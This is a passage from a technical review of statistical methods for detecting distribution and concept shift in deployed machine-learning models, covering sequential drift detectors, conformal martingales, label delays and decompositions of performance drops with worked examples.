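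A joint test on all the inputs would do better here, but it can also easily miss differences large enough to cause false alarms. If the total variation distance between the two input distributions is $\delta$, the false-alarm rate of the shuffle can exceed its nominal level by up to about $n\delta$, where $n$ is the number of cases in one sample. To keep this excess small, $\delta$ has to be much smaller than $1/n$. Even for a single yes-or-no input, a test can reliably detect only differences of around $1/\sqrt n$ or more. With 1,000 cases, $\delta$ has to be much smaller than 0.001, but the test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.03 or more.

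A study's design can guarantee that $P(X)$ is the same in both groups. For example, a hospital could take one set of patient records and randomly assign each record to the old or the new definition of sepsis. Any difference in $P(Y\mid X)$ would then come from the definitions. Comparing this year's patients with last year's offers no such guarantee, so the analyst needs one of the methods that allow for a difference in $P(X)$.

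### Testing the model's loss instead

Many analysts test whether the model's average loss has increased rather than whether $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a correct one. Average losses are far easier to compare than conditional distributions, because the loss reduces each case to a single number, however many inputs there are.

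But the two tests measure different things. In the bicycle example, the average loss rises although $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. A higher loss proves that $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed only if $P(X)$ is the same in both samples.

The average loss can also stay the same when $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. If a model's accuracy rises from 90% to 98% for younger patients and falls from 90% to 82% for an equal number of older ones, overall accuracy remains 90%. An analyst would have to check each group to find the problem.

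Some changes also alter the chance of an outcome without changing which outcome is most likely. In the earlier chain of risk factor, disease and laboratory test, reversing the effect of the risk factor left accuracy at 90%, but the chance of disease for someone with the risk factor and a positive result fell from 97% to 69%. That drop matters a great deal to a clinic that operates only when the chance of disease exceeds 90%, but not to one that only needs the likelier diagnosis.

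Log loss can reveal a change that accuracy misses. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. In the same example, log loss rises from 0.25 to 0.58 if the model keeps its old probabilities, although accuracy doesn't change. But log loss is still an average, so improvements in one group can hide deterioration in another.

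With enough data, a test for a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ can detect differences too small to matter. *Practically significant differences between conditional distribution functions* (2025) develops a test for whether the difference is large enough to be relevant, rather than whether it is exactly zero. The analyst has to decide in advance how large a difference is relevant.

### How many labels a loss test needs

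Suppose a model's accuracy is known to be 90%, and the analyst wants to detect a fall to 85%. The test should have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, and it looks only for a fall. With $p_0=0.90$ and $p_1=0.85$, the usual normal approximation gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.493+0.301}{0.05}\right)^2\approx 252.$$

A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 0.842 with probability 20%. Among 252 cases, the model would make about 25 errors if its accuracy were still 90% and about 38 if it had fallen to 85%. The threshold is about 33 errors.

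If the old accuracy is also an estimate, from a sample of the same size, the number of labels per period roughly doubles:

| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Labels needed, old accuracy known | Labels needed per period, old accuracy estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 5,700 | 11,600 |
| 88% | 1,470 | 3,030 |
| 85% | 250 | 540 |
| 80% | 70 | 160 |

The number of labels needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many. A handful would be enough to detect the large failures in examples A and B.

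Choosing which cases to label can also reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the fall from 90% to 85% comes entirely from one tenth of the patients, for whom accuracy drops from 90% to 40%. A random sample of 250 patients would include about 25 of them. If the analyst suspected that group in advance, six labels from it would be enough. Raising an alarm at three or more errors would give a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and power of 82%.

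These figures assume that the labelled cases are an independent random sample. That assumption fails if some outcomes arrive sooner than others, as when loans that default early are labelled before loans that are repaid in full. The figures also assume that the analyst runs the test only once. An analyst who tests again whenever new labels arrive needs a sequential test, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

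## Monitoring a deployed model as labels arrive

A fixed-sample test checks once, on one batch of data, whether the mechanism has changed. A deployed model keeps making predictions, and their outcomes arrive one after another, so a monitor has to check repeatedly.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose an analyst tests each day's cases at the 5% level and nothing ever changes. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is $1-0.95^{30}$, or 79%, and the analyst should expect about 18 false alarms in a year. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. It still reaches about 25% after 20 equal batches with a test after each, and an analyst who never stops testing will eventually raise a false alarm.

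In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) used simulations to test a standard lower confidence bound that should fail 10% of the time. It failed at that rate when they computed it once per sample. When they recomputed it after every observation, the share of runs in which it had failed at least once quickly passed 10%.

One fix is to divide the error budget among the tests, for instance by giving test $i$ a share proportional to $1/i^2$. With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets 3% and the hundredth gets 0.0003%. This is valid but more conservative than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between the tests.

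A sequential test instead guarantees that, if nothing has changed,

$$P(\text{the test ever raises an alarm})\le\delta.$$

The analyst can check for a change after every case and stop at any time. Monitors that run indefinitely commonly use a weaker guarantee, which sets a minimum for the average number of cases before a false alarm (the average run length).

### DDM and ADWIN

The classical detectors for data streams follow a classifier's errors. DDM, the Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues published in 2004, works as follows:

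1. After $t$ cases, compute the error rate $p_t$ and its standard error $s_t=\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)/t}$.
2. Store the values of both at the point where $p_t+s_t$ was lowest, as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$.
3. If $p_t+s_t$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$, issue a warning and start saving cases.
4. If it reaches $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$, declare a change, train a new model on the saved cases and start again.

For a model with a steady 10% error rate over 1,000 cases, DDM declares a change when $p_t+s_t$ reaches 12.8%. This takes about 24 more cases if the error rate jumps to 90%, as in example A, and about 700 if it rises to 15%. DDM is slower after a long good record because $p_t$ averages over the model's whole history. After 10,000 cases at 10%, detecting the rise to 15% would take about 1,400 more. A later version, RDDM, discards old cases. DDM also doesn't cap false alarms over time, because it applies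 a three-standard-error rule repeatedly.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, avoids the long memory. It keeps a window $W$ of recent errors and tries many ways of cutting it into an older part with $n_0$ cases and a newer part with $n_1$. It declares a change if the two error rates differ by more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}},\qquad m=\frac{1}{1/n_0+1/n_1}.$$

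It then drops the older part, so the window shrinks after a change and grows while the error rate is stable. The parameter $\delta$ caps the false-alarm probability at each step, not over the whole stream.

With $\delta=5\%$, a rise from 10% to 15% exceeds $\varepsilon$ only when each part has about 5,500 cases. A single planned comparison needs about 540 per period. Part of the difference comes from trying every cut, and the rest comes from a loose bound. Common implementations use a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors.

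*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compares 15 methods on six simulated streams and two real ones. Eleven, including ADWIN and RDDM, monitor a single classifier and retrain it after an alarm. The other four maintain an ensemble of classifiers. The score was the retrained classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

Nine of the 11 detectors performed similarly. The other two, FTDD and KSWIN, compare recent errors with older ones. On the two real streams, they averaged 0.54 with a simple classifier, against 0.78 for the other nine. On streams with abrupt changes, however, FTDD did best with a Hoeffding tree, averaging 0.69 against 0.58 to 0.63 for the others. Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of Hoeffding trees, averaged 0.94 on the same streams. Its lead probably comes from the number of trees and the way it replaces them rather than from better detection, since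 it also uses a detector such as ADWIN to decide when to replace a tree.

Khan and Sadaoui's evaluation provides little evidence about detection. They knew when each simulated change occurred but did not report detection delays or false alarms. Many of the single classifiers scored close to 0.5, which suggests that retraining failed, whether or not the alarm came on time.

### Betting that something has changed

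Another family of monitors turns each new case into a bet. It starts with a score for how badly the model did on a case, such as the absolute error of a prediction. The conformal p-value of the newest case is its rank among all $n$ scores so far, including its own:

$$p=\frac{\#\{\text{larger scores}\}+u\,\#\{\text{equal scores}\}}{n}$$

The random number $u$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, each rank is equally likely. The p-values are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

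A bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets against this. One bet multiplies the capital by $1.5-p$ after each case, so it gains when $p$ is below one half. For a uniform $p$ the average factor is exactly 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain if nothing has changed. A process with this property is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches $c$ times the starting capital is at most $1/c$. If an alarm is raised when the capital reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

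Suppose a model predicts how long patients stay in an emergency department, and its errors for nine earlier patients were 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 hours. Four new patients then arrive:

| New error, hours | Larger errors so far | $u$ | $p$ | Factor | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.97 |
| 7.5 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 2.27 |
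| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 3.17 |

The capital has tripled, which is weak evidence. Since each case can multiply the capital by at most 1.5, reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes at least 12 cases. If the p-values were uniform, the capital would typically shrink by about 4% per case.

A change could also make the errors smaller, which would tend to make the p-values large. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the capital among a bet on small p-values, a bet on large ones and no bet, and moves it between them as results come in.

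### Vovk's two kinds of evidence

Any change that affects the scores can make a conformal martingale grow. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) separates two sources of evidence for problems in which the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Vovk uses "concept shift" to mean a change in $P(X\mid Y)$, also known as conditional shift, rather than a change in $P(Y\mid X)$.

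Vovk detects what he calls concept shift by ranking each new case only among cases of the same class. If flu becomes more common but its symptoms don't change, a flu patient's rank among flu patients is still uniformly distributed. He detects label shift by replacing each score with the average score of its class and ranking the new case among all cases. The resulting p-values depend on the images or symptoms only through the class averages, so they respond to the order in which the classes arrive.

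When the whole sequence is exchangeable, the two streams of p-values are independent of each other. The product of the two capitals is therefore also a valid martingale:

$$M_t=M_t^{\text{concept}}\times M_t^{\text{label}}$$

On a logarithmic scale, the total evidence is the sum of the two parts.

Vovk applied this to 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. His score compared an image's distance to the nearest image of another digit with its distance to the nearest image of the same digit. An ordinary conformal martingale ended above $10^{18}$. The concept-shift part reached about $10^{10}$ and began rising only in the last 2,007 images, which were originally a separate test set. The label-shift part ended higher than the ordinary martingale, so the product of the two parts exceeded $10^{28}$. Vovk chose the betting parameters partly because they worked well on this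 dataset, and other scores often gave qualitatively different results. The evidence that a shift occurred is therefore more reliable than the exact division between concept shift and label shift.

The concept-shift part can stay flat when $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. In the earlier medical test example, only the share of ill people changed, so Vovk's method would attribute all the evidence to the label part, even though the chance of illness after a positive result fell. The split is less useful when the inputs cause the outcome. The method would count the commuters' switch to bicycles as concept shift because it changed $P(X\mid Y)$, although the risk of lateness for each mode of travel stayed the same.

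### Adapting to input shift before raising an alarm

WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' method, is designed for problems where $P(X)$ may drift harmlessly but $P(Y\mid X)$ should stay fixed. It weights each earlier case in proportion to the estimated density ratio between new and old inputs, and computes the p-value from the weighted ranks.

In the emergency department, suppose the errors of 7, 8 and 9 hours belonged to older patients, who made up a third of the nine. Their share then doubles to two thirds. Each older patient gets a weight of 2 and each younger patient a weight of 0.5. For an older newcomer with an error of 8.5 hours, the p-value rises from 0.15 to

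$$\frac{2+0.5\times2}{3\times2+6\times0.5+2}=0.27,$$

because large errors are less surprising in an older population. The bet then pays 1.23 instead of 1.35.

WATCH runs two martingales side by side:

1. The main one starts as an ordinary conformal martingale on the model's errors.
2. The other uses inputs only and scores each case by its distance to its nearest neighbour.
3. If the input martingale passes a threshold, WATCH trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, converts its output into weights and keeps updating them.
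4. If the main martingale passes its own threshold, WATCH raises an alarm.

When an alarm occurs, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a changed $P(Y\mid X)$ if the input martingale has stayed low, and an input shift too extreme to correct if it has also risen.

This diagnosis is only suggestive. If the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, WATCH reports an extreme input shift and misses the changed relation. A low input martingale doesn't show that $P(X)$ is stable. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if the estimated weights are exactly right, so a poor estimate can cause an alarm on its own.

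Prinster and colleagues tested the adaptation on a survey of American medical spending by changing which people entered the stream after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The shift was harmless because the model's 90% prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH didn't, and its intervals became narrower.

WATCH and the ordinary martingale were also tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a larger share of the images brightened at each of three levels. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level. WATCH raised one only at the most severe, where 30% of the images were still clean. These results are averages over only five runs, compared with 200 for the survey.

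### Tracking the loss instead

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore every change that leaves the model's performance acceptable. Their null hypothesis is that the average loss since deployment, $R_T$, has never exceeded the loss on the original population, $R_S$, by more than a tolerance:

$$R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

The procedure has three steps:

1. Use held-out labelled cases from the original population to compute an upper confidence bound on $R_S$.
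2. After each new label, update a lower confidence bound on $R_T$ that is valid at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most $\delta/2$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The loss must be bounded, as classification error is, and the cases must be independent, but the new data can keep drifting.

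In one simulation, measuring the error rate on 1,000 held-out cases left a margin of uncertainty of about 2.5 percentage points. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, an alarm would therefore require strong evidence that the error rate was above 17.5%. In a test on corrupted handwritten digits, moving the digit within the image was the only corruption that consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks the most harmless to a person.

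Averaging since deployment has the same drawback as DDM's long memory. If a model's error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and 90% afterwards, the average takes over 1,000 further cases to reach even 17.5%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with an average run length of at least $1/\delta$.

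They also tested conformal martingales on a harmful label shift, in which one class went from 25% to 75% of cases and accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. If the shift had already happened when monitoring began, the martingales didn't grow, because the shifted cases were exchangeable with one another. When monitoring began with 100 cases from before the shift, only a small fraction of 50 runs raised an alarm. Slow drifts were also hard to detect, and harmful and harmless ones produced similar curves. Only large, stepwise changes triggered alarms consistently. Each new case also joins the pool that later cases are compared with, so cases from a shifted distribution gradually stop looking unusual.

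Part of this weakness comes from the set-up. The martingales had at most 100 cases from the original population, while the risk tracker had 1,000. An analyst can start a martingale with the same held-out cases, as Prinster and colleagues did. They then introduced changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ and measured the average number of labelled cases before an alarm:

| Dataset | WATCH | Conformal, no weights | Risk tracking | WATCH with restarts | Risk tracking with restarts |
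|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The methods without restarts had a lifetime false-alarm rate of 1%, and those with restarts had an average run length of 20,000. Without restarts, WATCH detected changes three to five times as fast as risk tracking. With restarts, the difference was small on the medical spending data and absent on the bike sharing data, although Prinster and colleagues describe their method as significantly faster. The weights didn't speed up detection, but they reduced alarms about harmless input shifts.

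Risk tracking was at a disadvantage in speed here because it followed only whether each outcome fell inside the prediction interval, while the conformal score used the size of the error. The main difference between the methods is what their alarms mean. A conformal alarm doesn't show that the model has become worse, and a loss alarm need not mean that $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, as in the bicycle example. A hospital therefore needs to track the loss to know when to withdraw a model, but needs a test of $P(Y\mid X)$ to know whether a disease has changed.

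### Late and scarce labels

A fixed label delay leaves all of these tests valid, but it can matter more than the choice of test. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions a day, outcomes arrive 30 days later, and accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If a detector needs 116 labels from after the drop, the model makes about 35 extra errors on those predictions and another 900 during the 30-day delay.

Delay also slows relearning. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) trained two streaming forests on each case right after predicting it, then repeated the experiment with updates in batches. The accuracy of one, Adaptive Random Forest, fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on electricity prices with batches of 50, and from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover types with batches of 5,000. Its accuracy on ozone levels barely changed.

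Often labels are not just late but expensive, because an expert has to provide them. Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, developed CDSeer for this situation, partly at the telecommunications company Ericsson. It works in five steps:

1. Group the latest 1,000 cases into clusters with similar inputs.
2. Ask an expert to label one case per cluster. The expert may swap it for an easier case from the same cluster.
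3. Spread these labels, and a few recent ones from memory, to the unlabelled cases nearby.
4. Train a second model, the inspector, on the result.
5. Track how often the inspector disagrees with the deployed model, using an ordinary error-based detector.

Three of the test datasets had known changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ and, according to Pham and colleagues, no change in the inputs. The researchers compared CDSeer with ECHO, which requests labels for cases where its model has low confidence, and with the Page–Hinkley test, an error-based detector that had every label.

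| Dataset | Method | Precision | Recall | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network routers | CDSeer | 71% | 100% | 0.6% |
| | ECHO | 14% | 100% | 48% |
| | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| SEA | CDSeer | 62% | 80% | 0.6% |
| | ECHO | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sine | CDSeer | 48% | 80% | 0.6% |
| | ECHO | 100% | 50% | 0.03% |
| | Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |

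CDSeer found most of the changes with very few labels, but between a quarter and a half of its alarms were false. Each dataset had only two changes, so these figures are rough. Its way of spreading labels probably contributes to the false alarms. In example A before the reversal, patients with the code but not the symptom form a natural cluster, and a quarter of them are healthy. If the expert labels one of these healthy patients, the inspector may classify the whole cluster as healthy and so differ from a model that is working normally.

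Requesting labels only when a model has low confidence can miss a change. ECHO requested almost no labels on Sine because few cases had low confidence. If a model is confidently wrong after a change, this approach can leave its errors unlabeled. Labeling a small random sample avoids this problem because the cases are chosen regardless of confidence.

Labels rarely arrive in real time for safety classifiers, which judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. In the preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored the scores of four such classifiers without labels. The monitor compared a window of the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It detected 86.8% of the shifts, with an average delay of about 40 prompts for the 100-score window.

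Leong states that the experiment measured a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were benign and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that worked perfectly would also have triggered the alarm. The experiment therefore does not show that the monitor can detect failing classifiers. False alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative prompts.

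Leong also found that the kind of reweighting WATCH relies on can fail without any sign that it has. For three of the four classifiers, a logistic regression on the classifier's many internal features separated old prompts from new ones perfectly. Every old prompt then got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting corrected nothing. Compressing the features to 32 dimensions raised the coverage of the prediction sets by 33 and 20.5 percentage points for two classifiers, but Leong tested this only on shifts over time.

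### Whether window-based detection is ill-posed

Gower-Winter and colleagues object to change detection in general, because a detector compares groups of cases, and each group mixes several distributions if the process keeps changing. In their example, the mean of a variable climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Cutting the data in the middle gives two groups whose averages differ by only about 5. An early cut represents the start well but the end badly, and a late cut has the opposite problem. Choosing the right cut requires knowing when the process changed, which is what the detector is supposed to detect.

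Nobody can check most alarms on real data, because nobody knows when the changes occurred. Researchers often cite a model's improved accuracy after an alarm as evidence that the alarm was correct, but retraining on recent data can improve accuracy even if the alarm was false.

The argument holds for estimates of when a change happened and how large it was, and for recurring patterns. In the airline data described earlier, whose inputs follow a weekly cycle, a one-day window and a one-week window would lead to opposite conclusions.

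Whether a model's average error was higher in June than in May has a definite answer, even if the error rate varied within both months. A false-alarm guarantee also holds for any window chosen in advance, because if nothing has changed, every window has the same distribution. A badly chosen window reduces the test's power, however, and may hide a brief change completely.

Gower-Winter and colleagues support their case with results on 11 real or partly real data streams. Two ordinary random forests, rebuilt at regular intervals without a detector, had median ranks of 3 and 4 among 22 methods. Simple classifiers with detectors ranked between 9 and 16. When the streaming forests had to update in the same batches, one of the two rebuilt forests was the most accurate on every stream.

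Much of that gap comes from the forests rather than the absence of a detector. Among single Hoeffding trees, the plain version and the one reset on a schedule both ranked 13, while the version with ADWIN ranked 12 and the one with DDM ranked 9. Adding a detector to a weak classifier therefore helped a little, but much less than using a better classifier.

The experiment measures how well detectors trigger retraining, which is only one of their uses. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that detection is still useful but should explain where and how a process changed. For example, if a hospital's new monitors read five units too high, a model retrained every month would adapt to the wrong readings, and nobody would have a reason to recalibrate the monitors.

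## How much of a performance drop comes from a changed relation

When a model's average loss rises, part of the rise may come from harder cases and part from a change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Reweighting the training data can help with harder cases, but a changed relation may call for new labels or new inputs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces DISDE, a method that estimates the size of each part.

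### Comparing losses on shared inputs

Let $P$ be the old population and $Q$ the new one. $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ are the model's average losses in each population among cases with inputs $x$. An analyst can compare them only at inputs that occur in both populations, so DISDE uses a shared distribution $S$ with density

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

This is largest where both populations have many cases, and zero where either has none. The change in average loss is then

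$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{old to shared inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{shared to new inputs}}.$$

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients under 65 and then uses it for all adults:

| Age | Share of old patients | Share of new patients | Old error rate | New error rate | Share in $S$ |
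|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 75% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| 40 to 64 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 65 and over | 0% | 50% | unknown | 50% | 0% |

The overall error rate rises from 12.5% to 37.5%. With the shared age mix, it would be 14% under the old relation and 22% under the new one. Of the 25-point rise, 1.5 points come from the move from old to shared inputs, 8 from the changed relation and 15.5 from the move from shared to new inputs. The 15.5 points come mainly from patients aged 65 and over. There are no old data on these patients, so nobody can tell whether the relation between inputs and outcome has changed for them.

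The split also depends on the choice of $S$. If $s(x)$ were proportional to the smaller of $p(x)$ and $q(x)$, the two younger groups would count equally, and the three parts would be 2.5, 10 and 12.5 points. Cai and colleagues found that their qualitative conclusions depended little on this choice.

To estimate the averages over $S$, the analyst trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. Let $\pi(x)$ be its predicted probability that a case is new, and $\alpha$ the share of new cases in the pooled data. The weights are

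$$w_P(x)=\frac{\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))},\qquad w_Q(x)=\frac{1-\pi(x)}{(1-\alpha)\pi(x)+\alpha(1-\pi(x))}$$

for old and new cases, respectively. With samples of equal size, these are proportional to $\pi(x)$ and $1-\pi(x)$. In the example, $\pi$ is 25% for patients under 40 and 50% for those aged 40 to 64, so the weighted error rate of the old patients is

$$\frac{0.75\times0.25\times10\%+0.25\times0.5\times20\%}{0.75\times0.25+0.25\times0.5}=14\%.$$

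No weight can then exceed 1 on this scale, whereas an ordinary density ratio can be very large for a few cases. The method works for any loss that is an average over individual cases, which excludes metrics such as the F1 score.

### Tests on census and satellite data

Cai and colleagues trained a random forest on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job, then applied it in Maryland. They deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the changed relation, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 2.1 points to the change in inputs. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland.

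DISDE was also tested on a model trained only on people aged 25 or under and evaluated on the general population. It assigned 17.2 points of the performance drop to the move from shared inputs to new ones and almost nothing to a changed relation, as it should have. When the training data included other ages but over-represented young people, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

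A third experiment helps explain why matching feature distributions can fail. It compared two ways of training a network to classify land use in satellite images: ordinary training and DANN, which learns features with similar distributions in old and new data. Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to each network's learned features instead of the raw images. With ordinary training, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, none of it from a changed relation between features and land use. With DANN, it fell by 7.0 points, and the changed relation accounted for 5.3 of them. DANN had made the feature distributions more alike, but the features then related to land use differently in the two datasets.

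### How common changed relations are in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to five datasets, three from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and two covering taxi rides and road accidents. They tested 22 learning methods in more than 86,000 configurations, and used boosted decision trees (XGBoost) for the decomposition. The table shows the seven shifts they examined most closely. The last column gives the $R^2$ of a linear fit between the configurations' accuracies in the old and new populations.

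| Shift | Outcome | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to $P(Y\mid X)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City to Bogotá | taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | income of $50,000 or more | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | moved house in the past year | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
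| California to Oregon | severe road accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| New York State, 2010 to 2017 | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians | income of $50,000 or more | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by sampling different ages, so that the change in inputs would account for most of the performance drop. The low values of $R^2$ mean that the most accurate model in one population was often not the most accurate in the other, mainly when $P(Y\mid X)$ had changed.

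The paper claims more broadly that when performance drops by more than 8 points between two populations, most of the drop usually comes from $P(Y\mid X)$. The exact share of pairs for which this holds is uncertain, because the paper gives 80% in one place and 87.2% in another. It also describes the same 169 pairs both as all the possible pairs in these settings and as those with a drop of more than 8 points, although the New York pair lost only 6.4. The pairs are far from independent, since 150 of them start from just three states, one for each census task.

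Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, with shifts such as new schools, types of health insurance or levels of poverty. Accuracy loss correlated with the size of the change in $P(Y)$ (0.71) but had no clear relation to their measure of concept shift. They suggest that the remaining loss may come mainly from changes in $P(X)$.

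This is weak evidence against Liu and colleagues. Changed inputs or a changed relation can each change $P(Y)$, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between them. The suggestion about $P(X)$ rests on a 0.99 correlation between changes in the inputs and changes in the models' predictions, which Gardner and colleagues call exploratory. The distribution of a fixed model's predictions depends only on $P(X)$, whether or not $P(Y\mid X)$ changes.

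Gardner and colleagues also found a strong linear relation between accuracy on old and new data, with a correlation of 0.81. This is compatible with the low $R^2$ values in the table because they calculated the correlation across all their tasks together. If some tasks are easier on both old and new data, a pooled trend can appear even when there is none within individual tasks.

Both studies chose their shifts partly because models did badly on them, so neither estimates how often $P(Y\mid X)$ changes in ordinary use. Read cautiously, they suggest that a changed relation is a common cause of *large* drops when a model moves between places. There is much less evidence that this holds for shifts over time.

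### Where the relation changed most

To find the kinds of case responsible, Liu and colleagues used a procedure with four steps:

1. Compute DISDE's weights for the old and new cases.
2. Fit one model to the weighted old cases and another to the weighted new cases.
3. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the absolute difference between the two models' predictions.
4. Select the branches of the tree where this difference is large.

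For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled cases from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random Puerto Rican cases did.

Such a region isn't necessarily where the model lost accuracy, because a probability can change a lot without changing which outcome is more likely. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) also objects that fitting two models separately lets their errors accumulate, especially when the new population has few labels. If the true difference between two populations depends only on occupation, but each fitted model makes small errors related to age and education, the difference between the models may seem to depend on all three. The paper therefore looks for a small set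 of inputs that accounts for the difference in average outcomes.

### The missing-variable explanation

Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the inputs because many of the occupations in the Puerto Rican group depend on communication. The drop in accuracy then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, which fits the earlier account of omitted variables. But adding English proficiency brought no significant improvement when the model moved from California to South Dakota.

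Liu and colleagues conjecture that $P(Y\mid X)$ changes so often in tabular data because of missing variables. Later work has repeated this conjecture more than tested it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) state it as fact in the opening sentence of *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They studied 7,650 pairs of US states and territories across three census tasks, and used a language model to turn each person's record into numerical features. They then fine-tuned a small neural network with 32 labelled cases from the new state. For public health insurance, this raised performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst shifts.

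Adding a Wikipedia description of each state's economy improved performance by a further 1.4 points on average. This supports the missing-variable explanation only indirectly. Everyone in a state gets the same description, so a model trained on one state can't learn from it how the economy affects the outcome. Much of the gain may have come from the fine-tuning cases.

The West Virginia experiment shows that a missing variable *can* produce this kind of shift, because Cai and colleagues removed education themselves. The Puerto Rican case is a plausible real example. To show that missing variables cause *most* such shifts, researchers would have to record the suspected variables in many populations and check how often $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same once $X$ includes them. A change in how people record or define the outcome would produce the same statistical pattern even with no input missing.

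### Dividing the drop among causal mechanisms

DISDE divides a drop only between $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide it among all the mechanisms in a known causal graph. For any set $C$ of mechanisms, they consider a population in which those mechanisms have their new form and the rest keep their old one:

$$P_C=\prod_{i\in C}P_{\text{new}}(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)\prod_{i\notin C}P_{\text{old}}(X_i\mid \mathrm{PA}_i)$$

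The product includes the outcome. The value $v(C)$ is the model's average loss in this population minus its average loss in the old one.

Most of these populations never existed, so Zhang and colleagues simulate them by weighting old cases. The weight for a set is the product of the weights of its mechanisms, and the weight for one mechanism is

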